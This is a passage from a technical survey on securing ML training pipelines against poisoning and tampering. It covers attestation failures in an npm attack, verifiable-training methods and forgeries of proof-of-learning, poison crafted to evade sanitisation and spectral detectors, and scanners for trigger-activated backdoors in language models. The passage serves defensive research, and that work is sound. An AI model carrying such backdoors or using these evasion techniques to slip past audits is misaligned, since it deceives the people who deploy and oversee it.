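Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) shows that the Red Hat attestations contained evidence of the attack. The attackers could not change the protected main branch, so they created temporary branches that each lasted between one and 73 seconds. They added workflow files to these branches with the same names as Red Hat's real ones. Before accepting a package, npm checks the repository and the workflow's filename but not the branch. Boost Security inferred from this that Red Hat had not turned on the optional setting that restricts publishing to approved branches.

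The temporary branch's name was in each attestation and in Sigstore's public log, but nothing in the publishing process checked it. A rule that accepted only releases from the main branch would have rejected these packages, but not the TanStack packages, whose attestations correctly listed the main branch. Both jobs that published the malicious TanStack packages had failed, however, and according to SLSA, an alert for packages published by failed jobs would have caught the attack within minutes.

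Strict checks can also produce many false alarms. Santos-Grueiro tested a rule that raises an alert whenever any part of the signer's identity changes. The rule flagged 75.8% of packages with at least two keyless-signed releases, largely because the certificate includes the branch or tag, and many projects give every release a new tag.

Another rule, offered by the package manager pnpm, blocks a release if its evidence is weaker than that of an earlier one. It blocked 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. The rule can't help if a package never had attestations, and only 17.5% of the attacked packages in Santos-Grueiro's survey had earlier evidence to compare with. Given the access they had, the attackers could have got 15 of 17 flagged releases past the rule by adding evidence.

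Such rules should work better for a nightly training pipeline than for public packages. Every legitimate model comes from the same job and branch at about the same time, so the registry can require all three. It can also require that the job finished successfully and that the window's root hash appeared in the public log before training began. Two-person approval could cover any emergency fix that an engineer has to release by hand.

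### What the records are still good for

The Red Hat case suggests that provenance records are useful for investigating an attack, even though valid records can accompany malicious data or code. Red Hat used its internal build-system and dependency records, which were separate from the SLSA attestations, to confirm that none of its products contained the malicious versions, and closed the incident on 17 June. Public records helped outside investigators. Boost Security could still find the branch and exact version of the code behind a malicious package in Sigstore's log after npm had removed the packages and the attackers had deleted their branches.

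Suppose the mail provider finds that its spam filter lets through all mail from one fraudulent sender. If the hashes match at every step from arrival to deployment, nobody altered the data or the model between steps, so investigators can focus on poisoned mail from outside, malicious code among the recorded components, and anyone who could have falsified the records as they were made. If Monday's labels match the signed root but the labels used in training do not, investigators can start with the accounts that changed the label table between Monday and training.

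The records also make recovery safer. Once investigators know when the poisoned data arrived, they can use the chain of attestations to find every model trained on it and the last model trained before it arrived. The provider can restore that older model after checking its hash against the log.

Hashes can't recover anything the provider didn't keep. Rebuilding a clean model takes the original messages, code and settings, and experience with software suggests that some of these will be missing. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild published packages using only public information. Depending on the registry, between 53% and 87% of the completed rebuilds matched the originals, even though they ignored differences that don't affect how a package runs. The main obstacle was working out which version of the source code a package came from. Attestations helped, but mostly because projects that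 use them also tend to follow more careful development practices.

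## Checking that a model came from its recorded data

The mail provider's signatures on the Merkle root of the week's mail and on the hash of the new spam filter can both be valid even if an intruder made the training job use other data. To rule this out, an auditor needs evidence that the recorded mail and code produce this filter. The auditor can repeat the training, repeat parts of it from saved checkpoints, ask for a mathematical proof, or rely on hardware that attests to the code it ran.

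### Why honest reruns differ

An auditor can train the filter again and compare the new model's hash with the original's. The retraining must use the same records in the same order, the same settings and the same random numbers, which a program can regenerate from a recorded starting value called a seed. Even then the weights may differ, because computers round the result of each addition and the order of the additions affects the rounding.

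Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 back to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

Most training uses graphics processors (GPUs), which split long sums among thousands of parallel threads. Different GPU types split them differently, so their results differ slightly, and these differences grow over thousands of training steps. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, retrained a small image classifier from the same starting weights with the data in the same order. The new weights were about 96% as far from the original model's final weights as an independently trained model's were, so an auditor who tolerated that gap would accept almost any model.

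Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed the gap. In their method, the trainer and the auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round each layer's output to 32 bits, which usually erases the differences between GPUs. Occasionally a value lies so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one GPU rounds it up and the other down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded values near a midpoint, and the auditor rounds the same way where the two would disagree.

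Both sides also hash the weights at regular intervals and build a Merkle tree from the hashes. If the roots differ, the two sides can compare the trees to find the first checkpoint where the hashes don't match, which narrows down when the tampering happened.

With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The logs for ResNet-50 took up about 96 megabytes per step, or roughly 7.5 terabytes for the whole run of 78,000 steps, although the auditor had to correct only about 25 values per step.

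A dishonest trainer could falsify the logged directions to change the resulting model slightly. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could not plant a chosen backdoor this way, because every model available to choose from would still come from the correct data and settings. They did not test what a trainer could achieve with this method.

### Exact replays of larger models

Two projects from 2026 extended exact replay to much larger models. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights so that anyone can repeat any training step and get the same bits. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every machine. It also rounds extremely small numbers to zero on every machine, because Apple's GPUs do. Ordinary data-loading programs change the order of the records when the number of machines changes, so the researchers defined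 an order that depends only on the seed and the dataset.

Repeating the whole training run on one ordinary computer would take too long, so Donaghy and colleagues published a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Many volunteers can then each check a few steps, but the whole model is verified only if together they cover every step.

Training this reproducibly takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary training, according to *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own method reduces this time by avoiding rounding in the sums, since the order of additions doesn't affect the result if every sum is exact. It trains with 4-bit numbers, which have so few digits that the GPU's normal arithmetic could compute the sums exactly for 99.2% of the matrix multiplication results in the paper's test. The software checks that the normal arithmetic is exact and uses slower, exact calculations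 where it can't confirm this.

A model with eight billion weights came out identical on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs after 200 training steps. The method made each step take 12% to 61% longer with larger inputs, and up to 77% longer with smaller ones. Because a normal training run has far more than 200 steps, the experiment is better evidence that the arithmetic matches across GPUs than of how long it would take to audit a finished model.

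An auditor inside the company can avoid most of this by using the same type and arrangement of hardware as the trainer. Megatron Core, a program for training large models, has a deterministic mode that gives repeatable results under those conditions. Rhyner and colleagues list its overhead as 2%.

### Retraining the spam filter one night in twenty

If the provider retrains one nightly filter in twenty, it does 21 training runs instead of 20, or 5% more. If the 2% overhead of making runs repeatable applied to the spam filter too, the total would be 21 × 1.02 = 21.4 ordinary runs, an increase of about 7%. With the rounding logs, the increase would be between 27% and 49%, because the trainer has to keep logs every night, not only on the nights the auditor later checks.

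The auditor should choose the night at random after the provider has published the filter's hash. An intruder who knew the schedule would simply behave on audit nights. With a random choice, the chance of catching a single substituted run is 5%. If the intruder substitutes the filter every night for 30 nights, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

It takes 59 nights to reach a 95% chance of detecting the tampering. If the filter is trained from scratch each night, an intruder who wants a lasting backdoor has to tamper every night, which gives the checks more chances to catch them. An intruder who needs the backdoor for only one day will probably escape.

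With a warm start, one tampered run can affect many later filters. An audit of a later night would begin from the tampered weights, repeat that night's training correctly and find a match. Jia and colleagues therefore also require evidence for the starting weights and every earlier set of weights, back to a verified model or a random start.

The provider also has to keep 36 days of old mail to be able to repeat any of the last 30 nightly runs, since each run uses a seven-day window. If a night's training takes little computing, it may be simplest to repeat every run. This doubles the computing but catches every substitution, provided the auditor uses the reviewed code on a computer that the intruder doesn't control.

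### Proof-of-learning and how it failed

For larger models, an auditor can save time by checking only part of the run. In proof-of-learning, the trainer saves the weights at intervals and records which examples it used between saves. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and accepts the result if the new weights are close enough to the saved ones. In tests, a single step could be repeated almost exactly, even though a whole run could not.

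Jia and colleagues designed this method to settle disputes over who had trained a model. They proposed checking only the largest changes to the model in each pass through the data, because they expected a forged record to contain suspicious jumps. They argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as training. They tested the method on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50.

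In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found forgeries that took much less computation. In one, the forger takes the finished model and fills in a series of tiny, evenly spaced steps leading to it from a random start, then claims to have used a learning rate close to zero. When the auditor repeats a step, the weights hardly move, so the result falls within the tolerance for rounding differences. The forgery required no training and passed even when the auditor checked every step.

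Another forgery exploits the rule about large changes. In each pass, the forger does a few real training steps with a high learning rate, so that the auditor will select them, and invents the rest. Both forgeries work only if the forger can choose the learning rate. The mail provider's reviewed settings would prevent that, although Fang and colleagues did not test whether this is enough. They concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

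### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two checks on the data itself. One computes the seed from a hash of the whole dataset, and the seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one record changes both, so a forger can't start from the desired model and work out suitable data afterwards. The provider could use the Merkle root of each night's window as the hash.

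The other check uses the fact that a model does slightly better on examples it has just seen:

memorisation = average loss on held-out examples − loss on this example

This number should jump at the checkpoint just after the model trained on the example, and it did in public models with up to one billion weights. In tests on GPT-2 with 124 million weights, invented checkpoints showed no such jump. The auditor could also detect when the trainer had skipped as little as 5% of the examples between two checkpoints. Testing 1% of the examples adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, plus whatever is needed to repeat any suspicious stretches.

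The memorisation test can't reveal extra data, because the auditor has no copy of the hidden examples to test. Repeating the stretch of training that used the extra data can reveal it, but only if there is enough of it. Choi and colleagues say that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. If an intruder secretly trained the spam filter on 7,000 extra messages, those messages would make up 0.1% of the window, and this audit would probably miss them.

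### Proofs that keep the data secret

All the methods so far require the auditor to read the training data, which is a problem if the data is private mail. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that they carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. The trainer first commits to the dataset and the weights. A program then turns the arithmetic of training into equations and produces a short proof that they all hold. The auditor needs to trust the proof system but not the trainer's computers.

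*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, called Kaizen. For an image classifier with 10 million weights, Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 pictures. The proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes about a tenth of a second to check, however many steps came before. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) gives Kaizen's time as 15 minutes per step. At those speeds, proving one pass through a set of 50,000 pictures would take between 33 and 48 days. Srivastava and colleagues needed six seconds per step to train a similar model and audit it by repeating the training.

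The time needed to prove a training step varies greatly with the network and the proof system. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by using LoRA, so the proof covers changes to only a small set of added weights. The proof also shows that every training batch came from the committed dataset. Each step took 17 to 31 seconds to prove, depending on the number of added weights, and checking the final proof took less than 200 milliseconds. At 17 seconds a step, one pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 would take about 15 hours. Akgül and colleagues say that proving full fine-tuning still takes a lot of computation.

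The spam filter might be simple enough for a proof. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2023 system that took 72 seconds to prove one pass of logistic regression, a method that gives each feature a single weight, over 262,144 records. If the time grew in proportion, seven million messages would take about half an hour, plus a preparatory stage whose length the system's designers did not report. For models of this type, *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove that the weights are close to the mathematically best ones for the committed data without checking the training steps. This also stops a trainer from biasing the model through the choice of seed.

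The largest recent figures come from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tested models with up to 13 billion weights, for which the main operations took 131 seconds to prove. Its proof establishes how well a committed model scores on text that the auditor chooses afterwards, but not which data produced the model. A backdoored model could pass if the auditor's text didn't contain the trigger. Liang and colleagues consider proofs of the training itself out of reach of current techniques for large language models.

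### Training inside attested hardware

A trusted execution environment lets an auditor check a training run without repeating it or waiting for a slow proof. The processor signs a report containing a hash of the software it loaded, and the auditor compares that hash with the hash of the reviewed code. In Intel's version, as *PAL\*M* (2026) explains, a program can add its own values to the report while it runs. The training job could therefore add the root of the mail window and the hash of the new filter, which would link the filter to that window.

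Older environments cover only the main processor, which is too slow to train large models. The protected area can also include NVIDIA's newer GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the links between the chips are encrypted and the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation succeeds. For GPUs without this feature, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes that the GPU do the heavy calculations while the protected processor recomputes a random sample of them. The sample could miss a rare deviation, just as retraining one night in twenty could.

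The overhead can be low. Atlas slowed two fine-tuning pipelines by less than 8%. However, the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that the chip's keys are still secret. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all protection if an attacker extracts the attestation key from even one GPU. If the provider learned of such a theft a year later, it could no longer rely on its old reports, but it could still retrain any filter whose training mail it had kept.

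| Method | What the auditor must trust | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact retraining | The auditor's own computer | 1.61 billion weights for a full run; 8 billion for 200 steps | A second training run, plus 2% on matching hardware or 12% to 580% across different hardware |
| Proof-of-training-data | Statistical tests that miss small additions | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of training, plus any stretches repeated |
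| Zero-knowledge proof of full training | The proof system | 10 million weights | From under a second to 22 minutes per step |
| Trusted execution environment | The manufacturer and its keys | BERT, in the Atlas tests | Under 8% in those tests |

### Faithful training on poisoned mail

None of these methods checks whether the recorded data is safe to learn from. If the recorded window contains a spammer's poisoned messages, a second training run reproduces the backdoor exactly. The memorisation test correctly shows that the filter learned from those messages, a zero-knowledge proof is valid, and the trusted hardware signs an accurate report. Tan and colleagues note that bias also passes from the data to the model even when the trainer runs the algorithm correctly.

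These checks can therefore expose an intruder who changes the recorded data, the training job or the finished weights, but not a contributor.

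## Screening training data and new models for poison

A contributor's poison is in the recorded data from the start, so the mail provider can find it only by examining the messages or the filter trained on them. The simplest method is to have people read a random sample. If a share p of the messages is poisoned, the chance that a sample of n messages contains at least one poisoned message is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

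If a small fraction p of messages is poisoned, reviewers have to read about 3/p randomly chosen messages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned message. In the seven-million-message window, 7,000 poisoned messages make up 0.1%, so reviewers would have to read about 3,000 messages, which would take one person about eight hours at ten seconds each. With 250 poisoned messages, they would have to read about 84,000, which would take one person more than 230 hours.

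Reviewers could spread the 3,000 messages over a week by reading about 430 new ones each day. If 0.1% of each day's mail were poisoned, they would have a 35% chance of finding a poisoned message on the first day and a 95% chance of finding one by the seventh. Several nightly filters might be trained on the poison before anyone noticed it.

Reviewers can read far fewer messages if they sample where poison is more likely. Suppose all 250 poisoned messages were labelled by accounts less than a month old, and such accounts labelled 5% of the window, or 350,000 messages. Reviewers who sampled only from those would need to read 4,200. This search would miss an attacker who used hijacked older accounts.

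All these numbers hold only if reviewers recognise poison on sight. If they recognise one poisoned message in ten, they have to read ten times as many messages. They might never recognise the spam from a focused attack, because it looks like other spam and has the correct label.

### Checks on structure and statistics

Software can check every message. A schema test checks the structure of each record, for example that the label is either "spam" or "legitimate" and that the number of links is a whole number. A distribution test compares the batch with earlier ones. If a faulty update recorded every reply as a spam report, the share of mail labelled "spam" would jump overnight, and the test would stop the run.

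Schema and distribution tests are good at catching accidents, but an attacker can design data that passes them. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed poisoned emails in which every word count was a valid whole number, so a schema test would accept them. A distribution test has trouble detecting small attacks. Changing 1,000 labels in a day's million messages moves the share of spam by 0.1 percentage points. If that share normally varies by a full point from day to day, an alarm sensitive enough to catch the attack would go off almost daily.

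Distribution tests can still stop crude attacks. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes used messages so long that a check on average length would have exposed it. However, Nelson and colleagues expected that attackers could adjust their messages to get past checks on length or vocabulary.

### Rejecting messages that do harm

The trial-based defence that Nelson and colleagues tested on SpamBayes is called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It measures what each new message does to a small filter:

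1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the existing mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Count how many more mistakes the second filter makes on the test messages.
4. Repeat with five different draws, and reject the new message if the average harm is too great.

Every type of dictionary-attack message made the small filter correctly classify at least 6.8 fewer legitimate messages, on average. Ordinary spam reduced the number by at most 4.4, so a cut-off between the two values perfectly separated attack messages from ordinary spam. The test included only 120 ordinary spam messages, and the researchers called it preliminary.

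RONI would miss most backdoors, just as it missed focused attacks, because a backdoor causes no extra mistakes unless its trigger appears in the 50 test messages. The test messages also come from the same mail as the training messages, so earlier poison can distort the comparison. Screening a million messages a day would require about five million small training runs, which may be feasible for a filter that mostly counts words, but not for a large neural network.

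### Removing outliers

Another approach, called data sanitisation, removes records that look unusual and trains on the rest. Koh and colleagues tested five detectors, each set to discard the most unusual 5% of records with each label. They then designed three attacks to get past all five detectors.

| Detector | What it removes | How the attacks get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average | Records far from the average record with the same label | Keep each poisoned record just within the limit |
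| Distance along one line | Records far from that average, measured only along the line between the two labels' averages | Keep each poisoned record just within the limit |
| Loss | Records that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Group the poisoned records, so that the model gains more by fitting them |
| Main patterns | Records that the main patterns in the data do not explain | Group the poisoned records, so that they become one of the patterns |
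| Nearest neighbours | Records far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Group the poisoned records, so that they are each other's neighbours |

An attacker can group poisoned records together without weakening the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common types of linear classifier, copies of two records, one per label, can do as much damage as any more varied set of the same size if the detector's limits stay fixed. A defender could delete exact copies, but an attacker could avoid this by varying each one slightly.

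Adding 3% poison to a set of 4,137 emails from the energy company Enron raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24%. The first of the three attacks was too slow to run on film reviews, but another attack with the same share of poison raised the error rate there from 12% to 29%. The results depended heavily on the data, and the first attack made almost no difference on pictures of handwritten ones and sevens. Earlier work had proved that the two distance detectors protect that dataset when there is so little poison.

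The simulated attacker also had big advantages, including a copy of the clean training data and knowledge of the test set. Older attacks, which weren't designed to evade the detectors, all failed. Removing outliers is therefore still useful against an attacker who hasn't planned for it, but discarding 5% of the spam filter's window would remove 350,000 messages, almost none of them poisoned.

Human reviewers might do better than the detectors here, since Koh and colleagues note that their poisoned emails might not contain a single grammatical sentence. If 3% of the messages in a window are poisoned, reviewers would need to read only about 100 at random for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned message.

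### Looking for outliers inside the model

A trigger may be a tiny part of a record but have a large effect inside the model that learns it. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to find poisoned training examples. Their method first trains a model on the suspect data and takes the list of numbers, r, that the model computes internally for each example. For each label, it then finds v, the direction in which these lists vary most, and scores each example:

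score = ((r − average r for that label) · v)²

Poisoned examples tend to have high scores because the trigger pushes their lists in the same direction. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model. In the researchers' tests, this removed many, and often all, of the poisoned examples. After retraining, the backdoor caused errors at a rate within 1% of the rate for a model trained on clean data.

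The method adds a second training run every night, and attackers can design poison to evade it. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) uses poisoned pictures that don't show the trigger and have plausible labels. It tested spectral signatures on sets containing 100 poisoned pictures each, with the detector given the label to examine. The detector was set to flag 135 pictures per set, but it found none of the poisoned ones in most sets and almost half in the best case. The poisoned pictures' internal representations were too similar to those of clean pictures with the same label for the detector to separate them.

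### Models trained on separate parts of the data

Other defences limit the effect of poison without having to recognise it. Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote on every input. Like the vote among models from different days, this can withstand a limited attack, but the limit is on the number of poisoned records rather than on how long the attack lasts.

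A hash of each message decides which part it goes into. Because the hash depends only on that message, adding a message can't move any other message to a different part. One added or deleted message therefore affects only one model and can change at most one vote.

Suppose the leading answer has a votes and the runner-up has b. As in the vote among daily models, each changed vote can shrink the lead by two, so m poisoned records can't change the result if:

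2m < a − b, which means m < (a − b) / 2

For example, if 1,000 spam filters vote 800 to 200 that a message is spam, no set of 299 added messages could have changed the result. Altering an existing message counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the new version may go into a different part.

Even a unanimous vote among k filters can't tolerate more than k/2 poisoned records. To withstand 7,000 poisoned messages, the provider would need more than 14,000 filters, each trained on fewer than 500 messages, and nearly all of them would have to agree.

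Splitting the data reduces accuracy because each model learns from less of it. The last column of the table gives the number of added or deleted pictures at which half the test pictures were still both correctly classified and provably safe.

| Dataset | Training pictures | Models | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
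| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 39,209 | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

Using more models on the photographs lowered both accuracy and protection, because models trained on only 200 pictures each rarely agreed. For comparison, the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in the experiments on fading backdoors had an accuracy of 92%. The spam filter might lose less accuracy, because with 1,000 parts each filter would still have 7,000 messages, and the SpamBayes experiments used between 5,000 and 10,000. But the provider would have to run 1,000 filters on every incoming message.

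The results are much better if the attacker can change labels but not records, for example because an intruder has access only to the label table. All the models can then share a feature extractor trained on the whole dataset without labels. With 1,000 models, this version kept 89.02% accuracy on the photographs and tolerated 392 changed labels.

Anything the models share can break the guarantee. Levine and Feizi had to calculate image-rescaling constants separately for each part of the data, because constants from the full dataset could carry poison into every model. The spam filter's sender histories would cause the same problem here and in the vote among daily models.

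According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger can't fool models trained on clean data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each record to train several models, chosen in a planned pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproven conjecture is true, both voting methods are within a constant factor of the best possible protection when they use the most data-efficient training method.

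### Why the release gate passes a backdoored model

The release gate may still stop a model trained on poison that gets through these screens. But a gate that measures accuracy on ordinary inputs will usually pass a model with a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example of a model that, before poisoning, answers questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. After poisoning, it agrees with the wrong suggestion almost every time a trigger phrase comes first. Without the phrase, it still answers about 88% of questions correctly, the same as before poisoning.

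Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, measured this on a larger scale by building about 800 backdoored language models with between one and 70 billion weights, and training clean versions for comparison. Averaged over four standard tests, the backdoored models' accuracy was within about 2.5% of the clean models'. Scores on one of the four, a truthfulness test called TruthfulQA, changed by up to 10%. They fell when the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and rose when it made the model write negatively.

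A gate that checked each test separately might detect such a change. But Hughes and colleagues compared each model with a clean one trained in the same way, and a team that doubts its data has no such model. The provider could compare each new filter with the previous night's, although the previous filter might contain the same backdoor.

A poisoned model can even score higher than a clean one, in which case a gate that deploys the higher-scoring model would choose the poisoned one. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that attacks on models that process program code worked every time with only 1% of the data poisoned, and could lead developers to prefer the poisoned model. In *Malice in Agentland*, poisoned agents improved at their customer service tasks.

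### Poisoned test answers

The spam filter's gate has another weakness, because its test messages come from the same mail as its training messages. Suppose a fraudster uses hijacked accounts to get 1,000 scam messages a day labelled "legitimate". A test set of 100,000 recent messages would contain about 100 of them. The gate would mark the old filter wrong for blocking these scams and the new filter right for letting them through, as the poisoned data taught it to do. This would give the new filter an advantage of 0.1 percentage points, which could decide a close comparison.

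To avoid this, the provider needs test messages that staff have labelled by hand, stored where the pipeline's accounts can't change them. The messages that reviewers read when looking for poison could also be used for testing. At 430 a day, they would provide about 3,000 new test messages a week, so the test set would keep up with changes in spam.

However, a sample of 3,000 would include only about three of the scams, too few to affect the score noticeably. Reporting the results for known types of fraud separately would help more. Correct labels wouldn't expose a backdoor either, since the test set still wouldn't contain the trigger.

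### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

For language models, a defender can search for the trigger itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, published a scanner in February 2026 that needs only the model's files. It doesn't need the training data or any knowledge of the trigger or what it does. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, had found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples especially well. The scanner uses this in four steps:

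1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for generating text. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. It searches the outputs for strings that recur, with a technique that biologists use on DNA.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and scores the effect. With a real trigger, the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, and its output becomes more predictable and differs from its normal answer.
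4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The scanner doesn't always have to find the exact trigger, because part of it may be enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million weights, one piece of a five-piece trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence after the trigger. It also detected five of six models that had learned to write insecure code, a harder case because the output varies. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it found 83% of the fixed-sentence backdoors. BAIT, an earlier scanner that tries to reconstruct the backdoor's output, found 77%. ICLScan, another scanner, found 42%, even though the researchers had given it an exact description of what the backdoor did.

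The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. A false alarm rate that high would delay about six clean releases a month in a pipeline that released a model every night.

The researchers made 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, mostly with a fixed trigger phrase. They warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, so that inexact versions would no longer reveal the backdoor. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss backdoors that developers insert to identify their own models, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner works only on language models, so it could not check a spam filter built on another type of model.

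### When the trigger is a topic

Scanning is harder when the trigger is a subject or situation instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor activated by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The study didn't test the full method, because it used one generation setting instead of the scanner's 510. Still, the result suggests that this type of trigger may rarely appear in text a model generates without a prompt.

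Hughes and colleagues gave the defender more information. The defender knew what misbehaviour to look for and where in the prompt the trigger belonged, and tested about 24,000 candidate triggers to see which caused the misbehaviour most often. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. The researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates, so a defender without that help would probably do worse, especially with longer triggers. Three methods that used the model's gradients to build candidates step by step never found the trigger.

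Some models misbehaved so easily that the trigger didn't stand out. In one test, 97% of random candidate triggers made a safety classifier label harmful requests as safe. Backdoors tied to a subject also spread to related subjects. A model trained to misbehave on various names for Joe Biden did so up to 97% of the time when the prompt mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama. This spread gives a defender more chances to find the backdoor, but makes it harder to tell what the attacker intended.

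Qin, Hua and colleagues also assumed that the defender knew what the misbehaviour was, and looked for the trigger's meaning in the model's internal calculations. Their methods worked on simple test models but failed on more realistic ones.

### Combining defences

Each defence misses some attacks, so a provider will want to use several, but adding one can change how well another works. Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Landseer*, starting with 35 published defences against poisoning, privacy leaks, model theft and other risks. Eleven had no public code, four were unsuitable for the study's image data, and six would not run. They reproduced the remaining 14 and tested more than 700 combinations on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

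Defences applied before or during training interfered with others in more than 95% of combinations, where interference means that a measurement changed by more than 2%, for better or worse. For example, removing outliers before training and adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist deliberately altered inputs, both worked better when combined. Cleaning the model after training conflicted with adversarial training.

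The order of two defences at the same stage also mattered. Some owners watermark a model by planting a secret pattern in its training data, much as an attacker plants a backdoor, so that they can later prove the model is theirs. When another defence followed at a later stage, removing outliers before adding the watermark gave better results than removing them afterwards, probably because the outlier detector treats the watermark as poison.

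The study used one small dataset, and many of its combinations paired a poisoning defence with a defence against something else, so it provides little evidence about how well several poisoning screens work together. A second screen adds little if it misses the same records as the first, and Koh and colleagues designed their attacks to get past all five detectors at once.

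## Tracing and repairing a poisoned model

A customer of the hypothetical mail provider reports that the spam filter delivered a fraudulent invoice to the inbox. Every filter makes mistakes, so this may be an ordinary error. Before investigating, the provider should save the message, the filter that misjudged it and that filter's training data, because the pipeline will otherwise delete the oldest day of mail that night. Investigators can then check whether poisoned records caused the error and, if so, who supplied them.

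### Forgetting one cluster at a time

Removing records one by one would reveal little, because an attack usually depends on many poisoned records and no single one matters much. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, work by elimination instead. Their method starts with all the training data and discards groups that the error doesn't depend on:

1. For each record, calculate how the weights in the model's last layer would move if the model learned to have no opinion about that record, giving every label the same probability. Records with similar results have similar effects on the model.
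2. Use these results to split the records into two clusters.
3. For each cluster, briefly train a copy of the model to have no opinion about that cluster but keep its answers on the rest. The copy approximates a model that never saw the cluster.
4. Give each copy the misclassified input. If a copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model, discard the cluster it forgot as innocent.
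5. Split the remaining records again, and stop when no more clusters can go. The records left are the suspected poison.

The test in step 4 uses the loss for the wrong answer, which is low when the model assigns that answer a high probability. In one backdoor experiment, the original model's loss was 0.09. Forgetting an innocent cluster lowered it to 0.02, while forgetting a poisoned one raised it to 6.91.

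The table gives seven of the nine main tests. Precision is the share of flagged records that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned records that the method flagged.

| Dataset | Training records | Attack | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | Backdoor, wrong labels | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | Targeted, correct labels | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
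| ImageNet photographs | 1,281,167 | Backdoor, wrong labels | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,281,167 | Targeted, correct labels | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
| VGGFace portraits | 2,622,000 | Backdoor, wrong labels | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
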